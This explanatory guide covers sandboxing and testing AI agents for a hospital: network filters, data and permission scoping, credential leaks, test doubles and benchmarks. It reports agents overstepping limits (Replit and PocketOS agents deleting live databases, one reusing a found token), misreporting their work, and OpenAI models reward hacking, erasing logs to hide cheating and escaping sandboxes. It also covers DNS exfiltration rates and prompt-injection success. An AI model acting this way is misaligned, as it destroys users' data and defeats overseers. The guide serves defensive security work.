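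Address rules work for any kind of traffic, and they suit a hospital database whose address stays the same. They work poorly for large cloud services, where one range of addresses may hold thousands of customers' systems. They can also cancel out stricter rules. On Vercel, code can reach any machine in a permitted address range whatever the name rules say, and a policy that contains only permitted ranges leaves lookups unrestricted, even if those ranges cover only a private network.

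A DNS filter alone doesn't stop a program that already has a numeric address, because the program doesn't need a lookup. AWS's sample platform filters lookups but permits encrypted web connections to any address. AWS accepts this risk for a "confused agent", which makes mistakes but uses ordinary domain names, and says in the documentation that the design would not stop a sophisticated adversary. A hospital whose agent reads anything from outside should plan for the adversary, because that material could contain a prompt injection.

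AWS recommends using a DNS filter and a network firewall together, because each covers part of what the other misses. The price, which is small for a hospital but not for a single developer, may explain why some designs omit one. The sample platform's estimate is about $145 to $150 a month for its existing network protections, and about $274 a month for each connection point of a network firewall.

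The sample also has two defaults that a hospital should change. Its DNS filter starts in an observation mode, which records unapproved lookups without blocking them. The documentation suggests one or two weeks in this mode to learn which names the agents need, and the operator must then remember to turn blocking on. If the filter fails, the platform lets all lookups through so that sessions of up to eight hours aren't lost. That is reasonable for a coding agent, but when an agent handles patient records, losing a day's analysis is better than running it without the filter.

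### How long the patient file would take to leave

Lookups carry little data at a time, but even a slow channel can leak a large file if it stays open long enough. If a covert channel carried one kilobyte a second, which is an assumed rate and not a measurement of the AgentCore flaw, the patient file of about 100,000 KB would take just under 28 hours to leave. An open connection of 100 megabits a second could carry the same file in about eight seconds.

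The thief wouldn't need the whole file. Most of the roughly 2 KB in each stay's record is probably the ward comment and other text. A patient's age, dates, main diagnoses and outcome might fit into 100 bytes, which would cut the total to 5,000 KB and the transfer time to about 83 minutes. A password or access key would take well under a second to send.

Time limits help only if they are short. In an eight-hour session, the channel could carry 28,800 KB, enough for the complete records of 14,400 stays or the short version of all 50,000. In 14 days, the maximum lifetime of a sandbox on Google Cloud, it could send the full file twelve times.

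A slow leak gives the hospital a chance to notice. AWS's monitoring service, GuardDuty, can raise an alert when a virtual server appears to be sending data out through DNS lookups, and a file that takes 28 hours to leave produces a long trail in the logs. But the channel carries the full record of one hospital stay every two seconds, so if someone saw the alert and shut down the sandbox an hour after the leak began, 1,800 records would already have left.

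Slowing the connection is therefore a poor substitute for closing it. Before mounting the patient file, the hospital should block all outbound traffic, including DNS lookups. It should then test the block from inside the sandbox by trying to look up an outside name, connect to an outside address and reach a storage account the hospital doesn't own. All three attempts should fail.

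## How workspaces give agents data and permissions

Even with the network closed, the readmissions agent can read everything in the workspace that it has been given access to, so the hospital must also control how data enters the workspace and which other records the agent can open with its credentials.

### Four ways for data to reach the agent

An analyst using a code interpreter usually uploads a file. The agent gets a copy of that file and no access to the hospital's other data, so the analyst knows exactly what the agent can read.

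A mounted storage bucket is a cloud folder that appears inside the sandbox like a local one. It suits files that are very large or change often, but it usually holds more than the task needs. If the hospital mounts its whole research bucket to share one file, the agent can also open every other project's files, including any that colleagues add later.

In a notebook, the agent works through the kernel (not the operating system's kernel, but the process that executes the notebook's code and keeps its variables in memory). An agent that joins the analyst's open session gets access to whatever is already there, which might include a table the analyst loaded earlier for another project or a database connection that is still logged in.

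Data in a data warehouse, a central database for analysis, stays there when an agent uses it. The agent writes a query, and the warehouse checks the permissions, runs the query and returns only the result, which could be a count of readmissions by age group or all 50,000 rows. This route allows the finest control, provided someone has set narrow permissions.

### Code interpreters, notebooks and warehouses compared

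Anthropic, Google and Amazon offer hosted code interpreters. The limits below come from Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Google Cloud's documentation, and AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* and *Session management*.

| Provider | File limits | Session lifetime | Saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 GiB of disk space | Up to 30 days | Files; in newer versions of the tool, Python variables too |
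| Google Cloud | 100 MB for a whole request or response | Up to 14 days, adjustable | The contents of memory |
| AWS | 100 MB sent directly, 5 GB through S3 | 15 minutes by default, up to 8 hours | Files and data, until the session ends |

The patient file is about 100 MB, so it would be at or just over Google's limit for the whole request. Without the ward comments and other long text, it would shrink to about 5 MB and fit easily in all three. Neither Anthropic nor Google lets the agent install packages, but both include scikit-learn, which is enough to fit a readmissions model.

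Session lifetimes matter because patient data can remain in a sandbox that nobody is using. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the request gives the ID of an earlier one. It suspends an idle container after about five minutes, but a request with the right ID can revive it within its 30-day lifetime. Each container belongs to a workspace, Anthropic's term for a subdivision of the customer's account. A hospital with several research projects should give each its own workspace, so that one project's software can't reopen another's container.

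Notebooks can keep data in their saved output. Colab, Google's hosted notebook service, runs code on a temporary virtual machine, and variables and uploaded files are lost when that machine is deleted. The notebook stays in the user's Google Drive, along with anything the code printed. If the agent displayed ten patient rows while debugging, anyone the analyst later shares the notebook with can read them.

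In Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, upload limits hardly matter because queries run where the tables already are. Each session runs under a role that determines what its queries can read. If the agent saves a table of high-risk patients, the table remains after the session ends until someone deletes it.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

The agent can act with the user's own permissions, a shared service role or a role that an administrator has made for the task.

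Giving the agent the analyst's own permissions takes the least work. But analysts collect access over the years, and one who has worked on six projects may still be able to open the data for all of them, in which case the agent can too. The database also logs the agent's queries under the analyst's name, which makes it hard to work out later whether the analyst or the agent ran a particular query.

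A shared service role gives the agent the same permissions for every user, so the role has to cover the user who needs the most access. An analyst with access only to cardiology records could then ask the agent for oncology records and get them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Podala Narasimha recommends exchanging the user's login token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. Each service then allows only actions that both the user and the agent are permitted to take.

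A role made for the task is the safest of these for patient data because it can grant access to only the readmissions table. Someone has to create the role and remove it when the project ends.

On AgentCore, customers who set up their own interpreter can attach an execution role that determines which Amazon resources the code can reach. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, all code inside the interpreter runs under that role's identity. This includes code the model writes after reading a prompt injection.

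The role belongs to the interpreter, so anyone allowed to run code in an interpreter can use its role. The sample policy in AWS's *Get started with AgentCore Code Interpreter* gives a user access to every interpreter in the account. If a hospital copied this policy, an analyst with narrow access could run code in another team's interpreter, under that team's broader role.

**A sandbox with no internet access still exposes everything its role can read.** Suppose the readmissions interpreter can reach only S3, but its role can read every bucket the hospital owns. While looking for a list of diagnosis codes, the agent opens a bucket of psychiatric notes. S3 returns the notes because the role permits the request. The agent prints a few lines to check them, and the harness sends those lines to the model. The model's provider has now received records that the task didn't need, even though the network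 block worked and no outsider attacked the system.

### Amazon's starter role

Two security companies reported in 2026 that Amazon's own setup tool for AgentCore, the starter toolkit, created roles of this kind. BeyondTrust wrote in March that the toolkit's default role could read every S3 bucket in the account. The role also had full access to DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, and to every password and key in Secrets Manager, Amazon's credential store.

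Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that in the same toolkit, one agent's role could read and alter the memories of all the other agents in the account, run code in any code interpreter and download any container image. The researchers showed that one permission can help an agent use another, because an image can contain the identifier needed to find another agent's memory. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit creates a role if the developer doesn't name one, so a hospital could end up with a role this broad by accepting the defaults.

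Amazon's documentation confirms only part of this. The policy in the toolkit guide allows the agent to download any image in the account, but it lists no permissions for S3, DynamoDB, stored secrets or other agents' memories. The same is true of the roles in AWS's current *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*. Amazon may have shortened the printed policy after the reports, or the toolkit may have attached more than the guide listed. The second explanation has some support because Unit 42 published images of a generated policy with permissions that the guide leaves out.

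Amazon did not dispute that the roles were too broad and told Unit 42 that they "should never be used in a production system". In April 2026, AWS warned in its documentation that the policies its newer command-line tool creates were unsuitable for production. In its current documentation, AWS still reserves broad deployment permissions for development and testing.

A hospital that has used the toolkit should therefore inspect the role in its account rather than rely on the one printed in the guide. It should also write a separate role for the interpreter. BeyondTrust points out that AgentCore accepts the same role for an interpreter, an agent and a gateway (the component that connects agents to other services), although they need different permissions. For example, a gateway may have to fetch passwords, which code that fits a regression never has to do.

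Even the printed role includes a permission that lets the agent obtain an access token for a user by supplying only an identifier, with no check against the organisation's login system. The same page advises customers to deny that permission in production if their application can verify logins.

### Credentials in the agent's working files

Agents also come across passwords nobody meant to give them, and sometimes leave them where other people can read them. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes one way this happens with Claude Code, which stores the shell commands a user has approved in a settings file inside the project folder. If one of those commands contains a password, so does the file, and a developer who publishes the project as a software package may publish the file too.

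Lakera, an AI security company, scanned about 46,500 packages to see how common this was. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 packages contained the settings file and 33 of those files held live credentials. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the packages scanned, but about one in 13 of the published settings files. Standard scanning tools often miss these credentials because they are inside approved commands in the AI tool's settings file.

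Credentials also commonly leak through printed output. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents. They sampled 17,022 skills from one marketplace, searched them for code or text that handled credentials, and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. They found problems in 520 skills (3.1%), of which 83 were malicious and the rest careless. Print and logging statements, which developers add to find bugs, accounted for 73.5% of the careless leaks. These statements are more dangerous in an agent than in ordinary software because the model receives the output. If the readmissions script printed its full database login details to debug a failed connection, the hospital would have sent the password to the model's provider.

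Agents may also read credentials that happen to be in files they open for another purpose. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains that an agent connecting a program to an outside service often opens the project's configuration file to find the name of a key, and so reads the key itself. Docker cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that AI-assisted code on GitHub leaks secrets at about twice the usual rate. The AI may not be the cause, since people who program with AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. Docker also sells sandboxes for agents, which gives it a reason to emphasize the risk.

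Warning the agent does not reliably prevent leaks. In Udinmwen's report, the assistant that leaked live passwords had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. It is safer to keep credentials out of every file and variable the agent can read.

### What carries over from one user to the next

If two analysts take turns in the same notebook session, the second analyst's agent can read the tables that the first analyst loaded. Code interpreters such as AWS's reduce this risk by giving each session its own files and variables, but a developer can undo this protection by using one session for several people.

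Many agents also have a long-term memory, made up of notes that they write during one task and look up in later ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group whose agent records one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises those notes and reveals unpublished work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call accidents of this kind "unintentional cross-user contamination".

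Notes in a shared memory may include passwords. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Credential Is It?* using AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They put 763 past logins into one shared memory, which supplied the five most relevant notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, those notes included another user's login.

The agents rarely used the wrong login in these conditions. Given notes that the researchers had produced from templates, a DeepSeek model did so in either none or three of 60 runs, depending on the wording. In a deliberately hard test, So and colleagues then replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's and presented it as part of the user's records. All seven models used that login, in 80% to 94% of runs. The other person's account changed in up to 43% of runs, depending on the model. The benchmark's success check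 passed 29 runs in which the agent had used another person's access.

When So and colleagues wrote the owner's name into each note, misuse fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Much of it returned when the notes named the wrong owner, so the name has to come from a verified login.

These notes are a risk for a hospital even if agents seldom act on them, because the model's provider receives any colleague's password or patient's details that appear in the prompt. In So and colleagues' comparison, only a separate memory for each user removed the exposure. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which checking each note's owner also blocked the leak. Separate memories are simpler, because they don't depend on a check working every time. A hospital should also separate them by project, since one analyst may work on two studies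 with different approvals.

### Setting up the readmissions task

Suppose the hospital keeps its records in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. The sandbox can reach only one other machine, a proxy on the hospital's private network. An administrator prepares the data and the role with a few commands:

```sql
CREATE VIEW agent.readmissions WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT project_patient_no, age_band, discharge_weekday,
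         length_of_stay, diagnosis_group, readmitted_30d
  FROM hospital.stays_prepared
  WHERE discharge_date >= DATE '2025-01-01';

CREATE ROLE readmissions_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA agent TO readmissions_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON agent.readmissions TO readmissions_agent;
```

The rest of the setup is in the proxy, the harness and the sandbox. The numbers below are examples that a hospital would adjust to the task.

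1. The role can only read. `GRANT SELECT` gives it no power to change or delete records, so neither a mistake nor an injected instruction can damage the database through this role. The analyst can't save intermediate tables there and has to keep them in the sandbox.

2. The role can open one table. Strictly speaking, `readmissions` is a view, a stored query that behaves like a table, and the role needs no access to the records behind it. (The `security_barrier` setting stops specially written queries from revealing rows that the view filters out.) The agent can't wander into laboratory results or staff files, as long as the administrator hasn't opened those to every role. If the analyst later decides that laboratory results would improve the model, someone has to approve them and extend the view, which may take days.

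3. The view masks or omits identifying columns. A random number made for this project replaces the patient code, so nobody can use the code to link the rows to the hospital's other files. Age bands replace exact ages, and the length of stay and the weekday of discharge replace the dates. The ward comments are missing altogether, which removes a possible source of prompt injection. This step probably costs the analyst the most, because comments and exact ages may help to predict readmission. The analyst does need the random number, to keep all of one patient's stays in either the training data or the test data. If they fell into both, the model would look more accurate than it is.

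4. The proxy and the harness limit the number of rows. Fitting the model takes all 50,000, so a low cap on each query would make the work impossible, and an agent could get around it by sending more queries. Instead, the proxy counts rows over the whole session and stops at 150,000, enough to read the table three times. The harness separately cuts each printed result to 20 short lines before sending it to the model. This makes debugging slower and only reduces what the provider receives: over 200 tool calls, the model could still see 4,000 rows.

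5. The proxy holds the database credential. The script sends its query without a password. The proxy checks which session the query came from, obtains a credential that expires after 15 minutes, runs the query and passes back the rows. The agent can't print or save a password that it never had. A hijacked agent can still send queries through the proxy while the session lasts, which is why the narrow role matters. Podala Narasimha's design uses a similar arrangement, and AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* describes a gateway with its own role and detailed rules about what agents may do. The hospital has to maintain the proxy, and the analyst may have to adapt software that expects a password.

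6. The proxy logs each query, with the analyst's name, the agent's session and the number of rows it returned. Logs don't prevent anything, but they let the hospital spot unusual activity and work out afterwards which records an agent read. On AgentCore, Elastic notes, AWS records the creation of an interpreter by default, and a hospital should check that it also records each run. The analyst loses some privacy at work. The logs themselves need protection as well, since a query can mention a particular patient.

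7. The software that started the session ends it and deletes the sandbox. AWS advises customers to stop a session when they have finished with it. As in the Kubernetes setup, deletion clears any leftover patient rows. The analyst has to save the script and the results first, and repeating the analysis means loading the data again. Copies outside the sandbox, such as an uploaded file or the printed output in a notebook, need deleting separately.

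If the agent needs the data only once, the hospital can leave out the proxy. A staff member runs the query and mounts the result read-only in the sandbox, which has no database credential or connection. The readmissions task can work this way, and the only drawback for the analyst is that the agent can't fetch more data partway through.

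## Testing agents against APIs without touching live systems

The readmissions agent only has to read patient data. An agent that acts on the results, by writing risk scores into the patient record system or entering medication orders, needs permission to change records, so its mistakes could affect someone's care. The hospital can catch many of these mistakes by first connecting the agent to a test double, a stand-in for the record system.

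### Five kinds of test double

Many companies run a test version of their service. Stripe, a payment processor, calls its test environments sandboxes, although they separate test payments from real ones and don't confine any code. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, a program's API key determines whether its request is a test. With a test key, the program can create realistic customers, payments and refunds, but card networks never process the payments or refunds. Special card numbers simulate failed payments. Stripe's *Sandboxes* also gives a command that coding agents can use to create an anonymous sandbox without a Stripe account. This is a safe way to start, because without an account the agent has no live key to misuse.

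Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, runs its test version at a separate web address. Plaid's *Sandbox overview* describes fictional banks, a standard test username and password, and commands that simulate problems such as an expired bank login. An agent can also create test accounts through a connector.

If a provider has no test mode, developers can build a mock server from the API's specification, a machine-readable description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. They can also record real calls and replay the closest match. Both methods respond almost instantly and return the same response to the same request every time, but neither reproduces rules that the specification or the recordings leave out. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a demonstration payment service that declines charges above $100. A replay tool approves a test charge of $100.01 because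 nobody recorded a declined payment, and a mock built from a specification approves any correctly formatted charge.

A stateful simulated service has its own database, so later calls reflect changes made by earlier ones. *ClawsBench* imitates Gmail, Slack and three other office services. If an agent deletes an email there, the email no longer appears in its next search. Developers have to write this software and keep it consistent with the real service.

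A language model can also simulate the service. In Zhang's system, the model reads each request, keeps track of the previous ones and writes a response. Zhang tested it on 110 scenarios and counted a success only if the values the calling program relies on matched the real service's. The model succeeded in 93% of scenarios when it could read the service's source code and 18% when it couldn't, while replay succeeded in at most 1%. The comparison puts replay at a disadvantage, because the scenarios concentrate on errors and other unusual cases and the recordings lacked the contents of the responses. The 18% figure is probably the relevant one for hospitals, which can rarely see the source code of the record systems they buy. The model also takes 1.5 to 3 seconds per request.

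### A medication order from start to finish

Most large vendors of health record systems support FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data between programs. A hospital can therefore build a test record system from HAPI FHIR, an open-source server. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests medical agents on this server and gives each task its own container with one patient's record.

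Their records come from real Stanford patients, with identifiers removed and dates, demographics and some clinical values altered. For its own tests, the hospital could load the server with synthetic patients instead. Synthea, an open-source generator, produces them in FHIR format. (A generator trained on real records can still reveal something about the people in them.)

Suppose one synthetic patient has a low potassium result. The agent requests the patient's laboratory results, reads the value and sends the server an order:

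```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/test-0042"},
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {"text": "Potassium chloride, oral"},
  "dosageInstruction": [{"text": "20 mEq once daily"}]
}
```

The server saves the order, assigns it an identifier and returns a copy to the agent, but no pharmacy receives the order. The test software retrieves the patient's medication orders from the server and compares the drug, dose and frequency with the expected values. It should also confirm that nothing else in the record has changed. The test software then deletes the container so that the next run starts from the same record.

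Testers have to check the record because an agent's account of what it did can be wrong. When Liu and colleagues compared the failures of two leading models, the most common problem with actions was that the agent wrote the correct order in its notes but never created it. Other agents have carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in their reply.

The final state doesn't show everything either. If the agent opened another patient's file along the way, the record would look the same afterwards, so the test also needs to search the server's log for forbidden calls. The log also shows whether the agent placed an order twice and cancelled one of them. In a live system, the cancellation might come too late.

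Some test doubles can't support these checks. *MedAgentBench*, an earlier medical benchmark with 300 tasks and 100 patients, also runs on HAPI FHIR, but its server acknowledges orders without saving them, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). Its graders can therefore judge only the order the agent proposed, and an agent that looked up its order to confirm it would find nothing.

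### When the response goes missing

Suppose the agent sends the potassium order and the connection times out. The server may never have received the order, may have saved it but failed to deliver the reply, or may still be processing it. The patient could receive a double dose if the agent sends the order again, or no dose if it gives up.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on this problem. Li built six simulated services, including billing and email, and made particular calls fail in twelve ways. A ledger recorded every action the services actually carried out, including any the agent later reversed. Over 25,930 runs, the results depended heavily on the kind of failure:

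| What happened to the request | Runs in which leading models duplicated the action |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service was still processing it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models did well when replies were lost because they checked for the result before trying again. Their instructions also told them to do everything exactly once. Checking doesn't help while the request is still in progress, because the agent finds nothing, just as it would if the request had never arrived. Li proves that an agent that always finishes the task can't avoid duplicates by checking alone unless it knows the longest time a request can take.

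The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key, so the agent can safely resend a request with the same key. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and the overall share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When software attached the keys automatically, 99% of tasks were completed exactly once. *UndoBench* (2026) found no duplicates in 960 runs once the server discarded repeated requests.

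Idempotency keys prevent a second order, but the hospital can't tell from them whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), an agent system with a durable log of its actions recovered from all 300 interruptions, compared with 200 of 300 without the log and its related safeguards. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for a log, because Li's agents reported that they had completed the task in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

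The hospital should therefore ask its vendor whether the record system accepts idempotency keys, and make its test server time out on purpose. Many test environments don't simulate timeouts by default. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated services, included a tool for injecting errors but removed it from the evaluation, partly because random errors would add noise to the scores. Leaving errors out makes sense when comparing models, but a hospital needs to know how its agent behaves when the server fails.

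### Results from current test environments

Early test environments such as ToolEmu, AppWorld and tau-bench simulated tools, apps and customer service desks. Newer ones cover more services and add attackers and faults.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest sets of simulated services. It has more than 50, including versions of Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and their tools have the same names and formats as the real ones. Testers can reset every service to a chosen state. The benchmark has 6,682 tasks: 2,806 ordinary ones, 1,998 in which an outsider plants malicious instructions, and 1,878 in which the user is the attacker. A program checks the services afterwards, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through.

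The results for planted instructions vary widely:

| Agent software and model | Attack success, all areas | Attack success, medical services |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 49.1% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 65.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 19.1% |

Chen, Liu and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent, although attacks succeeded less often overall against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. They may have left OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 out because one of their comparisons covers only agents that complete at least 75% of the ordinary tasks. A hospital shouldn't choose an agent by its overall rate, since attacks on Claude Code succeeded about twice as often in medical services as across all areas.

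These rates don't predict how often a real attack would succeed, because the benchmark includes only attacks that an automated attacker had refined until they worked against another agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. Newer models may also resist better. In the test, agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out the harmful action before refusing it, probably because they send several tool calls at once. Someone reading only the agents' replies would miss this problem.

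PhysicianBench tests whether agents can do clinical work when no attacker is involved. Its 100 tasks come from real consultations and take 27 tool calls on average, with 670 separate checks in total. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46.3% of the tasks, but Liu and colleagues estimate that it would complete only 28% three times in a row. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 31.7%. Several newer generations of models have appeared since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. The gap between one success and three in a row is still a good reason to run each test repeatedly. For agents that only need to read records, *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) offers 2,931 clinical questions.

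### The Replit deletion and live keys within reach

A test double protects the live system only if the agent can't reach that system some other way. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, a platform for creating and hosting software. The agent had access to the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, and deleted it.

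SaaStr attributes the incident mainly to the lack of separation between development and production (the live system that customers use). Lemkin had assumed that the preview version of the app had its own database, but it shared one with the live version. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the platform didn't enforce it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

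Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the separation as a beta feature that month. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but not the production one. Some older apps kept sharing a database after a user copied the app, until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

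The separation has two limits that would matter to a hospital. First, for most apps, the agent can still read the live data through a continuously updated copy, so the separation protects records from deletion but not from disclosure. Second, changes to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, carry over to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, which helps only if the user understands the warning.

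Separate databases also don't help if the agent finds a live credential. In April 2026 an agent was doing a routine task in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), it ran into a credential problem and found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the live database and all the backups stored with it, which the founder said took nine seconds (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the token worked across environments and that the hosting company's API didn't require confirmation.

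The hospital should therefore keep live keys out of the test environment. An allowlist at the network boundary can add a second barrier, although this works better with some providers than others. Plaid's test service has its own address, so an allowlist can permit it and block the live service. Stripe uses the same address for both modes and only the key differs, so an allowlist can't block real refunds while permitting test ones. Stripe's website may also show a sandbox while the agent's code runs with a live key, so the label on the screen is not a reliable safeguard. Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with live mode, so the hospital should use one of the newer sandboxes.

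### Real data and real messages in a test system

Developers often want to copy live data into a test system, because real records contain odd cases that invented ones lack. But test systems usually have weaker protection and more users. Wise, a money transfer company, tells customers not to put real data in its sandbox because the access controls differ from those in production. If the hospital copied its patient records into a test server, an agent could leak them from there just as it could from the live system.

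Using synthetic patients avoids most of this risk, but Liu and colleagues point out that synthetic records usually lack the irregularities and combinations of illnesses found in real ones. The hospital could use synthetic patients for nearly all its testing and save a small set of de-identified records for the last round. The server holding those records would need the same protection as the live system.

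A test can also contact real people. Plaid's test service sends no emails or texts, and Stripe's sandboxes don't email customers by default, although a user can manually send an invoice from one. A copy of the hospital's record system might have no such protection. If it kept the live system's mail settings, a test order could send a real patient a message about a drug nobody prescribed. The hospital should replace every phone number and email address in the copy with ones reserved for testing, and block outgoing messages from both the test server and the agent's sandbox.

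Webhooks, the automatic notifications that programs send each other, need the same care. Plaid's test service sends nearly all the webhooks that its live service would. If someone set a live hospital system as the recipient, that system might act on an event that never happened.

### Behaviour that differs from the live service

In Plaid's test service, a transfer doesn't change the account balance or appear in the list of transactions. An agent that checks its work would conclude that the transfer had failed and might send it again. The tester might then try to fix a fault that the agent would never show in production. More dangerously, an agent may pass every test on a simplified service and fail on the real one.

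Comparing a test double with the real service reduces the problem. *ClawsBench* (2026) checked its simulated services against calls recorded from real accounts, fixing 11 recurring types of bug and documenting 65 quirks of the real APIs. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that simulated tools built from observed behaviour responded much more like the real ones than tools built from documentation alone, which tended to return generic error messages. Few developers go this far for every service. MultiVerse, for example, matched only Google Calendar to live accounts. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures how accurately language models simulate a service when given the current state and the rules, and warns that services with unstated rules need separate validation.

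The hospital would learn most by comparing its test server with its own record system, using a few dozen ordinary calls and every error it can safely trigger. Plaid recommends another round of testing with live data before launch. The hospital could do this by letting the agent read live records and propose orders, while a clinician decides on each one and enters it by hand. The agent wouldn't need permission to write until its proposals had matched the clinicians' decisions for some time.

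## Sandboxes for running experiments and testing models

A hospital that tests one agent may need a few hundred runs, but research groups and AI companies often need many thousands, because they compare several models on the same tasks or repeat an experiment under different conditions. Their sandboxes have to protect the results as well as the machines. If a run can read the answer key or files left by an earlier run, its score doesn't reliably measure the agent's ability, even if no code ever leaves the sandbox.

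### One container per run

Many universities run experiments on a shared cluster. A scheduler called Slurm gives each job its processors and memory, and Singularity, container software for clusters, supplies the job's programs. A research group could run the scripts its agent writes with a job like this (the numbers are examples):

```bash
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --time=04:00:00
#SBATCH --cpus-per-task=8
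#SBATCH --mem=32G
singularity exec --containall --net --network none \
  --bind /bench/task17/public:/task:ro \
  --bind /runs/task17-attempt3:/work \
  /images/matsci-2026-09.sif python3 /work/analysis.py
```

The harness, which stays outside the container, submits this job whenever the agent asks to run a script.

Singularity starts a new container for each script, and only the `/work` folder carries over from one script to the next. The group creates an empty `/work` folder for every attempt, so attempt 3 can't copy from attempt 2. The `.sif` file is a fixed software image, so a software update can't explain a difference between two models. The `#SBATCH` lines allow the script four hours, eight processor cores and 32 GB of memory.

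The `--network none` setting cuts the container off from the network, so the image must already contain every package the agent may need, and this is hard to predict in open-ended research. Groups that let agents install their own packages usually add a package mirror, which requires the container to connect to at least one other machine.

The `/task` folder holds what the agent may see, which the code can read but not change. The answer files belong on a machine that the job can't reach. After the attempt, the grader copies the contents of `/work` to that machine and compares them with the answers.

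OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how a looser separation can fail. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software package and could test its version against a hidden original. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. Logs need to be kept separate from the agent too, just as answers do. In other runs, OpenAI's models tried to erase or alter their own records to hide cheating from the grader, but they couldn't reach the logs that the graders and monitors used.

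### AUTOMAT: reproducing findings in materials science

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUTOMAT, a benchmark for clusters of this kind. AUTOMAT has 85 claims from recent papers, each centred on a numerical result that supports the paper's main conclusions. The agent has to work out the procedure, run it and report whether the evidence supports the claim.

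For each task, the agent receives the claim, the paper, a file of basic information and sometimes the original scripts or data. It doesn't receive the step-by-step procedure, which specialists wrote with information from the papers' original authors. Huang and colleagues also stripped the papers of links that might lead to the original code, although they hadn't seen any agent follow one. Removing links is a weak safeguard if the container can reach the internet, because an agent can still search for the paper's title.

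The claim often states the number, so an agent could report the right figure without doing the work, even though the procedure is hidden. A second AI agent therefore evaluates each attempt. It has the hidden procedure, inspects the commands, logs and output files, and gives a score from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as a success. When human specialists scored 40 of the runs without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, their scores were within one point of the evaluator's 80% of the time. The check was useful in one case where an agent matched the published figure almost exactly but used a different subset of the data, and so hadn't tested the claim.

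Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 53% of the claims in AUTOMAT, the best result of five setups. Codex with GPT-5.4 came last with 23%. Agents did much better when the task included the original code or data, with success rates from 37% to 71%. When they had to reconstruct the method from the paper, every setup except Claude Code with Opus almost always failed. Newer models would probably score higher. AUTOMAT contains only claims that specialists had identified as reproducible, so it doesn't test whether an agent would recognise a false one.

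The most common failure was an incomplete procedure, which affected 47% of Opus's runs and 66% of Codex's. Execution or resource failures affected between 14% and 40% of runs, depending on the setup. Research groups should look closely at these failures because the sandbox can cause them. Even a capable agent will fail if the time limit is too short or the image lacks a package it needs. At OpenAI, tasks that the sandbox had made impossible caused a more serious problem than a misleading score.

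### What OpenAI's sandbox allowed

The incident that Prasakis cites happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. The sandboxes had most of the parts described above. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python, and the company controlled the network boundary separately.

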